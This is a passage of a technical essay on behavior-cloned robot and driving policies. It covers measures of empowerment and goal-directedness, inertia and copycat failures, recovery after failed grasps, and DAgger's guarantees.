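Researchers already have a quantity that could test this account. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future from a given state. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, define it with a set of "skills", which are different ways of behaving that a policy can switch between. Pick a skill z at random, let the agent follow it from state s, and look at a later state s⁺. Empowerment is the most that s⁺ can reveal about which skill it was:

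$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\pi}\, I^{\pi}(s^{+}; z \mid s)$$

The symbol I stands for mutual information, measured here in bits. If six skills take the robot from the hall to six different rooms, and the later state always identifies the room, the hall scores log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If the robot could reach all eight end states from the side room, the side room would score 3 bits. If the stairwell has only one state, every skill ends in the same place, so the stairwell scores zero.

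The time limit affects these scores. With enough time, a robot that can retrace its steps can reach all eight places from either the hall or the corridor, so going north keeps no more options open than going south. Only entering the stairwell would then put any of the eight places out of reach. A test would have to fix the number of steps in advance.

Garg and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, the maximum in the formula, from effective empowerment, which is what a particular set of skills achieves. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) explains that potential empowerment rates a state, while effective empowerment rates a set of policies. An ordinary clone is a single policy with no skills to switch between, so its effective empowerment is zero everywhere. The useful measurement would be the potential empowerment of the states it enters.

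Earlier methods estimated empowerment by letting the agent act. Garg and colleagues estimate it from recordings alone and use the estimate to help a learner explore simulated tasks. They don't apply it to drifting clones. Their estimator learns from recorded states, so it would need data from beyond the demonstrations to be reliable in the states a clone drifts into. In a simulator, it would be simpler to copy the current state and count the states reachable from it.

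No published experiment appears to have measured reachable options or empowerment in drifting clones, though one would not be hard to run. An experimenter could put many separately trained clones into unfamiliar states and, say, twenty steps later, record how many places each can still reach. Policies that move at random and policies that always repeat the most common recorded action would provide baselines. The experimenter would also need to vary the building's layout. If the clones still choose the wide doorway when it leads only to a closet, they are responding to open floor rather than to the number of places beyond it.

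## Whether behavior alone can reveal a goal

A clone that leaves the side room by the south door may be heading for the dock, replaying a turn from one of the recordings, or going south as it always does, whatever the room looks like. Several research groups have tried to define when behavior justifies attributing a goal. Their definitions help in designing an experiment that could distinguish these explanations, and in seeing where it could mislead.

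### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can attribute goals and beliefs to a system to the extent that this helps us predict what it does. We don't need to suppose that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because physics already predicts its path. But a game-playing computer's inner workings are hard to follow, and we can predict many of its moves by assuming it wants to win.

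MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The calculation starts from a candidate goal, written as a utility function U that gives each outcome a value. It then compares how well the goal and pure chance predict the policy's actions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\ln \pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

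Here π is the policy under study and |A| is the number of available actions, so an action chosen uniformly at random has probability 1/|A|. π′ is a model of a system that pursues U with a given degree of success. For each degree of success, the model is the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. The formula uses the degree of success that best predicts π, so even a policy that pursues a goal clumsily can get a positive score.

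In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based model gives the cheese square a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A model that gives each square a probability of 0.5 averages ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

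The score can be read as the amount of evidence for the goal. At a score of 0.69, each observed move is twice as likely under the goal as by chance. At 0.19, the factor is only about 1.2, but over ten trials it compounds to about 7. Longer tasks allow higher totals, so a score is hard to interpret without the maximum for its task.

### Four identical doors

Suppose the side room has four identical doors, one on each side, and only one leads back to the corridor. The robot's input includes a floor plan that marks this exit, and the clone always heads for the south door.

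If the exit is always south, the goal "get out" predicts the clone's choice with certainty, while random choice would give that door a probability of a quarter. The score is ln 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible. If the experimenter instead puts the exit behind each door equally often, the clone gets out on a quarter of the trials, as it would by choosing at random, so the goal doesn't help predict its choice and the score is 0. A clone that found the exit 80% of the time, wherever it was, would score 0.67.

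The always-south clone behaves identically in both experiments. It gets a perfect score in the first only because its habit happens to lead to the same door as the candidate goal. A test therefore has to move the goal while holding the clone's habits fixed, by changing only the mark on the plan and keeping the same trained weights, starting position and view of the doors.

The mark has to be there, though. Without it, a person who badly wanted to get out would also score 0.

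### Where the score misleads

A policy that reliably gets the worst outcome can score as high as one that reliably gets the best. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because the formula also includes models that do worse than chance. A clone can even score higher for failing at a goal than for achieving it. Suppose the candidate goal is "stay out of the stairwell", and the experimenter moves the stairwell among four doors. A clone that enters it every time scores 1.39. One that always avoids it, choosing evenly among the other three doors, scores only 0.29, because a clone choosing at random would avoid it three times in four.

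MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident. They also suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. That change seems necessary for drifting clones, because a clone that has learned the wrong correction can consistently do worse than random.

The other difficulty is that a broad enough class of candidate goals can fit almost any behavior. The always-south clone fails on the goal "get out", but the goal "be behind the south door" predicts its behavior perfectly. More generally, any policy that always takes the same action in a given state gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this extreme by defining goals over outcomes rather than actions, but their definition still allows the goal of being behind the south door, because that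 is an outcome.

In one experiment, researchers widened the goal region in a small grid world from one square to four and computed the best policy for each size. The world had a cliff along one edge. The score for how well the true goal predicted the policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a wider target is easier to hit by accident. When they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behavior better.

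Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go much further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that there is no general answer to questions such as whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They may be right about goals in general, but choosing between the three accounts doesn't require an objective measure of goal-directedness. The accounts make different predictions about which door the clone will take, and an experimenter who writes down the candidate goals before the trial can check those predictions.

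Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a maze with no cheese. Every way of moving then does equally well, so a search for cheese looks the same as aimless wandering, and MEG is 0 for both. This limits what researchers can learn by removing an object. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, the robot arm still closed on empty space, which was good evidence of a habit. But no policy could have put the missing bottle in the basket, so MEG for that goal would have been 0 whatever the arm did.

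MEG covers only the states that a policy visits, so a high score in the corridor doesn't show how goal-directed the clone is in the side room. To measure that, the experimenter has to start the clone in unfamiliar states and calculate the score there.

### Agents, devices and random policies

MEG compares a goal with pure chance, but chance is the weakest of the deflationary explanations. A habit is a more serious rival. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a goal directly with habits. They call a system a device if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal does. Starting from even odds, they calculate

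$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where M_g is the average probability that a set of goal-seeking models gives to the observed actions, and M_d is the same for a set of devices. Their test world is a grid with four balloons. Each goal-seeking model heads for one balloon and occasionally errs, while each device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move.

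The odds that a straight run to a balloon came from an agent rather than a device were more than 900 to 1. The odds were even higher for a clumsy trip that took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach by any simple reaction. Running in circles and following walls were classified as device behavior. A hundred random moves were 92% likely to come from a device, although neither kind of model explained them well.

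The result depends on which devices are on the list. A clone that replays a long, winding route from a recording doesn't fit a rule based on one square and one previous move. If the route happens to end at a balloon, the calculation could classify the clone as an agent. To be useful for drifting clones, the list would need to include devices that take the average action and devices that replay training sequences.

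Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also compare two ways of producing a policy. One draws a random reward function and finds a policy that does well on it. The other draws a policy at random. The score is a ratio:

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward, then a good policy for it})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}$$

One can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell policies that came from a reward function from those that did not. If the classifier gives a policy a 75% probability of having come from a reward function, the ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

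This measure mixes up two of the accounts. In the original side room, six of the eight places where a run can end lie to the north. If the rewards at all eight are random, the best reward is to the north three times in four, while a random first move goes north one time in four, so going north scores 3. The best reward is at the dock, to the south, one time in eight, so going south scores 0.5. The option-preserving move therefore scores as six times more goal-directed than the move toward the demonstrators' goal.

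Xu and Rivera found the same tendency in randomly generated worlds with ten states. Policies scored higher if they passed through states with more exits and lower if they stayed in one place. Xu and Rivera take this as a sign that the measure works, because they expect goal-directed systems to seek power. But the tendency makes the measure less useful for separating the second account from the third.

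### Lacking a goal and lacking the ability

A clone that fails the four-door test might have no goal of getting out, or it might be unable to read the floor plan. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a system uses:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full use of its abilities}-\text{random performance}}$$

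Suppose separate tests suggest that a clone could find the exit 60% of the time, but it gets out only 40% of the time. Choosing at random would succeed 25% of the time, so the score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(0.60 − 0.25), or about 0.43. If the clone never got out, the score would be −0.71, which avoids MEG's problem with worst outcomes.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models on tasks that required measuring simulated blocks before building towers with them. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most fell short of a full score. The researchers could estimate a model's ability by asking it to do each step separately. Researchers can't, however, ask a robot policy that outputs only motor commands where the exit is.

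Looking inside a network can show what a policy has learned when its behavior doesn't. Zhang and colleagues did this with π0.5 and found that the network had located an object correctly even though the arm usually went to the object's old place. In their view, a policy's default behavior need not reflect everything it has learned to do. So if a clone goes to the wrong door, that is stronger evidence about what drives its behavior in that state than about what it has learned.

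Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested both a model's behavior and its internal activity. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were.

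Some mazes contained a key but no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward it. In mazes with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time. The model may have been keeping its options open, since a key can be useful later, or it may just associate keys with progress because they usually matter in stories and games. To tell which, an experimenter could replace the key with an unfamiliar object and explain in the prompt what it opens.

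*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another recent measure, a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades a system's purpose on a scale starting from "purely reactive" behavior. The grade depends partly on how well the system's goal survives attempts to redirect it. Stability alone is poor evidence of a goal here, because a clone that always drives east is impossible to redirect whether or not it has a goal.

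### What changing the world can show

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep turning the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room.

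Most trained policies, like the thermostat, no longer learn, because their weights are fixed. If the dock moves, the demonstrators and the training process together adapt, even if the existing clone doesn't. Some of the purpose in a clone's behavior may therefore belong to the people it copied.

A frozen clone can still respond to a change that appears in its input, such as a new mark on the floor plan. A behavioral test can check for only this kind of adaptation.

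Even a perfect test in one building may not show what the clone will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for systems known to pursue a given goal competently. In its example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything observed so far. Under one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%; under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The system's past choices don't show which model it uses, so nobody can predict which treatment it will pick.

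Varying the environment helps with the related problem of identifying which goal a system has. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify the reward that an agent pursues. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a procedure for choosing which environments to try next. In simulated mazes, this procedure did much better than methods that used observations from only one environment. Both results assume that the behavior comes from pursuing a reward, which is in dispute for a clone. They support moving the dock, but the clone's behavior must still be compared with what habits would produce.

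### An experiment for the three accounts

A designer could keep the room's doors shut and looking alike throughout, so that all the relevant information is on the floor plan. The designer could move the dock or change the number of places behind a door, but not both at once.

| What drives the clone | The dock moves | The usual door is blocked, but a detour is open | One door gets many more places behind it |
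|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Same spread of choices | Finds the detour only by luck | Same spread of choices |
| A default action or a replay | Same movement | Pushes at the blocked door, if it used that door before | Same movement |
| The demonstrators' goal | Goes toward the new place | Takes the detour | Same choice, unless the dock is now closer that way |
| Keeping options open | Same choice | Takes the open door with the most places beyond it | Switches to that door |

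Only the goal account predicts that the clone follows the dock, and only the option-preserving account predicts that it follows the number of places. The blocked door helps distinguish a goal from a simpler rule such as "move toward the dock's mark". A clone with that rule would follow the dock in the first test but push against the blocked door in the second.

Any change to the plan could alter a network's output, even if the network has not learned what the plan represents. The experimenter should therefore also make irrelevant changes, such as drawing a potted plant in a corner, and check that the clone's behavior stays the same. If the dock is placed behind each of the four doors in turn, a network with arbitrary outputs would still have a 1 in 256 chance of picking the right door every time. Repeating the test in new rooms, or after retraining the clone from new starting weights, would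 reduce that chance further.

Psychologists have a fourth test, called outcome devaluation, which separates goal-directed actions from habits. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how the experimenter trains an action that earns some outcome and then makes the outcome worthless. A goal-directed action stops, while a habit continues. With the robot, the experimenter could mark the dock as out of order. A clone that still drove there might be acting from habit, or its goal might be to reach the dock rather than to charge. It might also not have learned what the mark means, because its demonstrators never drove when the dock was broken.

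## Whether clones react when their actions fail

A blocked door can distinguish a clone with a goal from one with a habit, because the clone with a goal should look for another way round. Suppose the robot in the side room heads for the corridor and finds the south door jammed. If its habit is to replay a recording, say four moves south and then six east, it will still make the eastward moves and end up against the east wall. If its habit is to always output "south", it will keep pushing at the door.

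Repeating a failed action doesn't prove that a clone has no goal, though. Many clones choose each action from the current observation alone. If pushing a door changes nothing that the camera can see, such a clone will keep pushing unless its policy is random, because it has no record of its earlier attempts. How a clone responds to a visible failure, such as an object still on the table after the gripper has left, is better evidence of whether it has a goal.

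### Cars that stop and never restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks to drive in CARLA, a simulator with two small towns. The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The clone received a camera image, its own speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". It drove well in many conditions, but sometimes it stopped, for example at a red light, and never moved again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and count a run as an inertia failure if the car stands still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time runs out.

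The recordings make this habit easy to learn. They contain ten states per second, so a 30-second wait at a light would produce 300 states with the car stationary. The demonstrator presses the throttle only in the last one. A network that learns "at zero speed, stay still" is right in 299 of the 300 states without having to find the traffic light in the image.

The loss function makes this problem worse. These networks minimized the absolute error of their actions, and the best constant prediction under that loss is the median. If a network uses only the speed reading when the car is stationary, its best throttle setting is the median throttle at that speed, which is exactly zero. That zero throttle then looks like a local version of the constant output that Kang and colleagues found in image networks.

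Codevilla and colleagues found that the share of runs that failed because of inertia grew with the hours of training data. They also report how runs ended. A car that stops permanently will time out, so the share of runs that timed out is an upper limit on the share with permanent stops.

| Test setting, no traffic | Timeouts, 10 hours of data | Timeouts, 100 hours of data |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 1% | 2% |
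| Training town, new weather | 1% | 1% |
| New town, familiar weather | 13% | 8% |
| New town, new weather | 4% | 42% |

The large rise occurred only when the town and the weather were both new, and success in that condition fell from 91% to 55%. The extra 90 hours came from the same town as the first ten, so they added many ordinary waits but little variety. A network that relies on its speed reading when the image is unfamiliar would behave this way, although the table can't show that this is the reason.

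Chance also affects how a clone behaves. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random training seed. One ran into other vehicles more often, while the other timed out more often and tended to stop even when there was no danger. Both had the same demonstrator, so the demonstrator's goals can't explain the difference in how readily they stopped.

The clones had better training in correcting their steering. While recording, the researchers occasionally pushed the demonstrator's steering off course and kept its corrections as training data. They did nothing similar for stopping. A good driver never sits through a green light, so the recordings contained no example of ending an unnecessary stop.

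### Copying the previous action

Many inputs besides the speed reading can mislead a clone in this way. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, and a clone that relies on it does well on them. On the road, that clone fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the clone brakes. A clone trained with the dashboard hidden has to watch the pedestrian and drives better.

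In one experiment, researchers added the demonstrator's previous action to some clones' input in several simulated tasks. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the clones had the same network design and learned from the same pool of demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed far more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the number made the clone better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in held-out demonstrations but worse at playing.

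De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in other researchers' earlier driving experiment, which took place in a video game. A clone that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it went about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that even when the previous action isn't shown on the screen, a network can often infer it from two successive observations. They expect clones to copy it when it is easy to infer and the demonstrator's actions change slowly. At a light that turns green, a clone that repeats the last action mispredicts the demonstrator only once, when the demonstrator switches from brake to throttle, but if it were driving, it would never leave the light.

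Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six simulated robot tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. The prediction error for the clone was about 3 times smaller on a running robot called HalfCheetah and 38 times smaller on a humanoid. Across the tasks, clones with more predictable actions tended to get less reward. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some HalfCheetah clones, placed at rest, never started to move.

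### Caution or repetition

Several results favor repetition as the explanation for a stopped car, although a single stop would also fit two others. The policy could be stopping out of caution, since the road is unfamiliar, a crash would end the run, and a stationary car rarely causes one. It could also be preserving its ability to act later, since a wrecked car can't go anywhere.

The 42% of runs that timed out were in a town with no pedestrians or other cars. In the same setting, clones trained on 100 hours of data crossed on red at 78% of traffic lights, compared with 64% for clones trained on 10 hours. A car that had become more careful should have run fewer red lights, although this measure may leave out cars that stopped at a light and never crossed it.

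Codevilla and colleagues also reduced the problem without changing the roads, by training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image as well as to drive. This encouraged the network to use visual signs of when cars move and to rely less on the speed reading. In the empty new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90%. Some stops remained, but many of the original failures evidently had nothing to do with danger on the road.

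Most of a cloned driving policy's permanent stops turned out to be unnecessary when its inputs were better chosen. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) reduced permanent stops by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%, even though they note that a car that uses more throttle is more likely to hit something. Their system compresses what the car observes into 128 numbers, keeps the two that help predict the demonstrator's speed, and chooses the car's speed from those alone.

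HalfCheetah is a clearer case because it runs across an empty plain with no traffic, so caution is a poor explanation for why a clone never starts moving.

A permanent stop also doesn't keep any options open. A car stopping to preserve its options would drive on once the hazard had passed. An experimenter could test what causes a particular stop by feeding the stationary car a false speed reading. If the car drives off, the true reading was keeping it stopped, and if it stays, the cause was probably something in the image.

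### Confused causes or a feedback loop

De Haan and colleagues call these failures causal confusion, meaning that the clone mistakes something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action for its cause. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reject that diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. Confounding means an association in the data that a controlled experiment would not reproduce. They found no true confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, because the clone can observe all the relevant variables, including the previous action. Given unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, cloning would learn the right rule, since the recordings would include plenty of cases where the brake light is on and the driver releases the brake.

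On this view, limited data or a network that can't represent the demonstrator's policy causes the problem, and feedback makes it worse. The clone's few errors occur mostly where a misleading input matters most, and each error changes that input. If a car brakes by mistake, its input at the next step includes "braking" as the previous action, so it brakes again.

Spencer and colleagues measure how much this can cost with a ratio C, the largest factor by which the clone visits any state more often than the demonstrator does. Their bound on the clone's extra cost is

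$$\min(H C u \varepsilon,\ H^2 \varepsilon)$$

where ε is the error rate on the demonstrator's states and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Suppose the demonstrator is stationary at a green light for a tenth of a second per run, and a stuck clone for 30 seconds. C is then 300. For a one-minute run with ten steps per second and u = 1, the bound is 180,000ε, only half of the older H²ε. If the demonstrator never visits a state that the clone reaches, C is infinite and the improvement disappears.

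The finding that more driving data made clones stop more often doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues, because their argument requires data that covers the relevant situations, and more hours in one town may not provide that. They also concede that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if something the clone can't observe influences the demonstrator. This may have happened in CARLA, where the demonstrator knew positions that the camera might not have shown.

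The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for choosing among the three accounts. Both explanations attribute the stopped car to an input that happened to predict the demonstrator's actions, and neither requires the policy to represent where the demonstrator was going.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, observe that without an expert to label new states, each version of the problem has so far needed its own fix. They also prove that no amount of data eliminates one related shortcut. In their setting, a large robot model stays fixed while a small added network learns to correct it from moments when a human operator takes over. The small network's target is the operator's action minus the model's action. For example, if the model would move the gripper 3 millimeters left and the operator moves it 5 millimeters right, the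 target is 8 millimeters right.

If the small network receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly. The small network then has to learn the operator's whole action from only a few corrections, and the large model's skill goes unused. More data can't remove this shortcut, because it is an exact solution to the training problem. Leaving the model's action out of the small network's input does remove it. The proof doesn't extend to stopped cars or copied actions, where, as Guo and colleagues note, the misleading input only happens to predict the right answer.

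### Recovery after a failed grasp

Robot arms provide a more direct test, because a missed grasp is easy to see and usually easy to correct. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, used a cheap arm whose imprecise motors cause many such failures. The four tasks were moving a pen, sorting blocks by color, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. They trained four policies on 100 human-operated demonstrations of each task, then ran each policy 20 times per task, 320 runs in all. Three of the policies were vision-language-action models pretrained on other data, and the fourth, ACT, had no such pretraining.

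They counted a recovery when a policy returned to a workable state after a failure and went on with the task unaided.

| Policy | Successful runs, of 80 | Recoveries | Recovery rate | Failed runs with a "state mismatch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 | 8 of 26 | 30.77% | 16 of 35 |
| Wall-X | 41 | 8 of 39 | 20.51% | 24 of 39 |
| ACT | 27 | 2 of 31 | 6.45% | 52 of 53 |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 1 of 31 | 3.23% | 38 of 54 |

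In a state mismatch, the policy acts as if the task were at a different stage than it is. Yu and Qiu give the example of a robot that tries to carry an object after failing to grasp it. The robot that turns east in front of the jammed door makes the same mistake, and replaying a sequence of actions would produce it too. State mismatches appeared in nearly all of ACT's failed runs but in fewer than half of π0.5's. In more than 90% of each policy's failed runs, the robot repeated actions without making progress. One failed run could be counted under several problems.

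The recovery counts are small. If the failures were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between π0.5 and ACT about 3% of the time. The gap between π0.5 and Wall-X could easily be chance.

Recovery rates also differed widely between tasks. Snack packing accounted for 11 of the 19 recoveries. In that task, the robot normally reaches for another snack after packing one, so a clone that misses a snack and continues its usual routine may pick it up on the next round without having detected the miss. But color sorting also involves several objects, and the four policies together recovered from only 1 of 39 failures in that task, so repeating a routine doesn't reliably produce recoveries.

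In *FoRe*, Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) suggest two reasons why clones continue after a missed grasp. The first is that in successful demonstrations, the arm's position indicates how far the task has progressed, so a raised arm means it is time to carry the object. After a miss, the arm may rise anyway, and the clone then receives the same position input as when it should be carrying the object. The second reason is that the demonstrations contain few examples of going back. On the first explanation, the arm's position is another misleading input, like the car's speed.

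Their remedy uses separate policies for grasping, carrying and retrying, with a hand-written controller that switches between them. If the gripper should be holding something but the force sensor reads close to zero, the controller starts the retry policy. On a set of simulated tasks with a suction gripper, this raised π0.5's success rate from 86% to 92% and a weaker model's from 69% to 88%. Missed grasps were evidently causing many of these clones' failures. The remedy changes too much at once to confirm the role of the arm's position, and the controller detects the failures rather than the clone.

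### Pushing against an obstacle

In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare a policy before and after further training, keeping the network and its inputs the same. The policy first learned from 300 demonstrations to fit a square part onto a stick. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each action. A run earned a reward only if the part ended up on the stick.

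In the illustrated example, both versions of the policy drift slightly and the part hits the stick. The base policy keeps pushing the part against the stick until time runs out. The further-trained version lifts the part, lines it up again and fits it. No demonstration contained a collision, so neither version could have copied this correction.

Further training on outcomes, using reinforcement learning, produced the correction that imitation alone had not. The further-trained version used the same camera, so the base policy's failure was not due to a missing sensor or a network incapable of the correction. This fits the view that the base policy had learned movements without learning what they were for. But reinforcement learning also let the policy practice in states like the collision, so the improvement could come from practice as much as from a newly learned goal. One illustrated example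 also can't show how often the base policy gets stuck. Its overall success rate on the task was 24%, compared with 45% for the best further-trained version.

A system that compares predicted outcomes can also help a clone without retraining it. In *ForkCast*, Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) hid objects or made them slip during simulated tasks, and the unmodified π0.5 succeeded in 13.3% of runs. Success rose to 30.0% when they added a system that predicts the result of carrying on, moving the camera or planning a new arm movement, and chooses the most promising option. The best fixed rule for using the same repairs reached 21.7%, so part of the gain came from choosing a response to suit the failure, which π0.5 did not do well by itself.

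### Where a retry comes from

Some clones do recover, which raises the question of whether they are pursuing an outcome. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps to answer this by sorting failures by what recovery requires. It tests six robot models from 2,178 simulated situations, collected from failures that robot models had caused themselves. When repeating the failed action was enough to recover, success ranged from 7% to 57%, depending on the model and the group of tasks. When the robot first had to clear away an obstruction it had created, success ranged from 0% to 12%.

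A clone can pass the easier test without detecting any failure. If the cup is still where it was, a policy that always reaches for the cup will reach for it again. The harder test requires an action that was not part of the original task and is useful only because it makes the task possible again. A clone with the demonstrator's goal would have a reason to take that action, so the low scores count against the idea that clones extrapolate the demonstrator's goal to new states. The scores are not conclusive, because the models may also have lacked the skill or failed to detect what had changed. One model's recovery rate on the largest group of tasks rose from 19% to 25% when it also received a picture of the initial scene.

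Liu and colleagues also found that models recovered more often when they executed 4 actions before taking a new observation than when they executed 32. These clones therefore respond to their observations after a failure. Executing long chunks of actions reduces compounding error by preventing bad reactions, but also prevents useful ones.

A clone that tries again after a miss may only be copying a retry from a similar state in its training data. People who operate a robot arm by remote control miss grasps and try again, and the clone learns these retries unless someone removes them. The SO-101 arm is so imprecise that its operators probably missed fairly often. Pretraining on large robot datasets makes copying more likely, because those datasets may contain many uncounted retries. That could explain why π0.5 recovered more often than ACT, but pretraining alone is not enough, since SmolVLA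 was also pretrained and recovered only once.

*RoboHarness-RL* (2026) shows how hard such behavior is to interpret. It compares a robot policy trained only on examples with the same policy after reinforcement learning, in 183 starting situations where both versions failed. The examples-only version averaged 2.4 pick-and-place attempts per run at 2.2 different locations, and the version with reinforcement learning averaged 3.2 attempts at 2.9 locations. Trying a new location looks more like pursuing an outcome than like repeating a movement, but the object may have moved after each attempt, or the policy may have copied retries in the examples. Researchers could test whether it copied them by removing all retries from the examples, retraining the policy and checking whether it still retries.

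## Whether expert corrections teach a goal or only more responses

Engineers usually deal with drift by adding examples of recovery to the training data. An expert shows the clone what to do in states it reached through its own mistakes, and the clone trains again. This often works very well, but what the clone learns is less clear. If an expert labels the side room with the action "south", the robot will probably leave that room correctly next time. It may have learned only the way out of that room, or it may have learned to look for the way back to the dock.

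### The DAgger algorithm

The best-known way to collect such labels is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. The expert does the task, and the designer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy runs. In some versions a weighted coin flip at each step decides whether the policy or the expert acts, and the expert's share shrinks from round to round.
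3. The expert labels every state in the run with the action it would have chosen there, whoever was acting at the time.
4. The designer adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose the robot slips into the side room under the first policy and pushes against the east wall for twenty steps. The expert labels all twenty states "south". The robot keeps pushing during that run because the labels take effect only after retraining.

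The proof that repeated rounds of expert correction work treats training as an online-learning problem. Each round measures the error of a policy, trained on the labels from all earlier rounds, on the states it reaches. Online-learning theory shows that, averaged over many rounds, such a method does nearly as well as the best single policy chosen with hindsight. So if one policy can fit all the collected labels, at least one of the trained policies must have a low error rate on the states it reaches by itself. With plain cloning, the designer knows only that the error is low on the expert's states.

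### Recoverability

A low error rate can still be expensive if single mistakes are costly. The recoverability parameter μ measures this. It is the same quantity as u in Spencer and colleagues' bound, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over:

$$\mu=\max_{s,a,t}\left[Q_t(s,\pi^*(s))-Q_t(s,a)\right]$$

Here π*(s) is the expert's action in state s, and Q_t(s, a) is the total reward from step t onward if action a comes first and the expert does the rest. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state DAgger's bound for n labeled runs and |Π| candidate policies, up to a constant factor, as

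$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim \frac{\mu H\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

The left side is the difference in expected total reward between the expert and the learner. Suppose the robot earns one point for each step on course and loses two points for a wrong step in the corridor, one for going the wrong way and one for coming back. With μ = 2, H = 100, a million candidates and 1,000 labeled runs, the bound is about 2.8 points. If the robot can fall into the stairwell at the start of a run, μ is about 100 and the bound is about 138 points, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the robot could lose.

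When μ is small, this looks much better than the quadratic bound for cloning. But the linear bound for cloning with logarithmic loss, H ln|Π|/n, is only about 1.4 points in this example. The hidden constants differ, so this doesn't show that cloning is better. Foster and colleagues also prove that labeling online can't improve on the linear bound in general without further assumptions about the candidate policies, even in tasks where mistakes are easy to correct.

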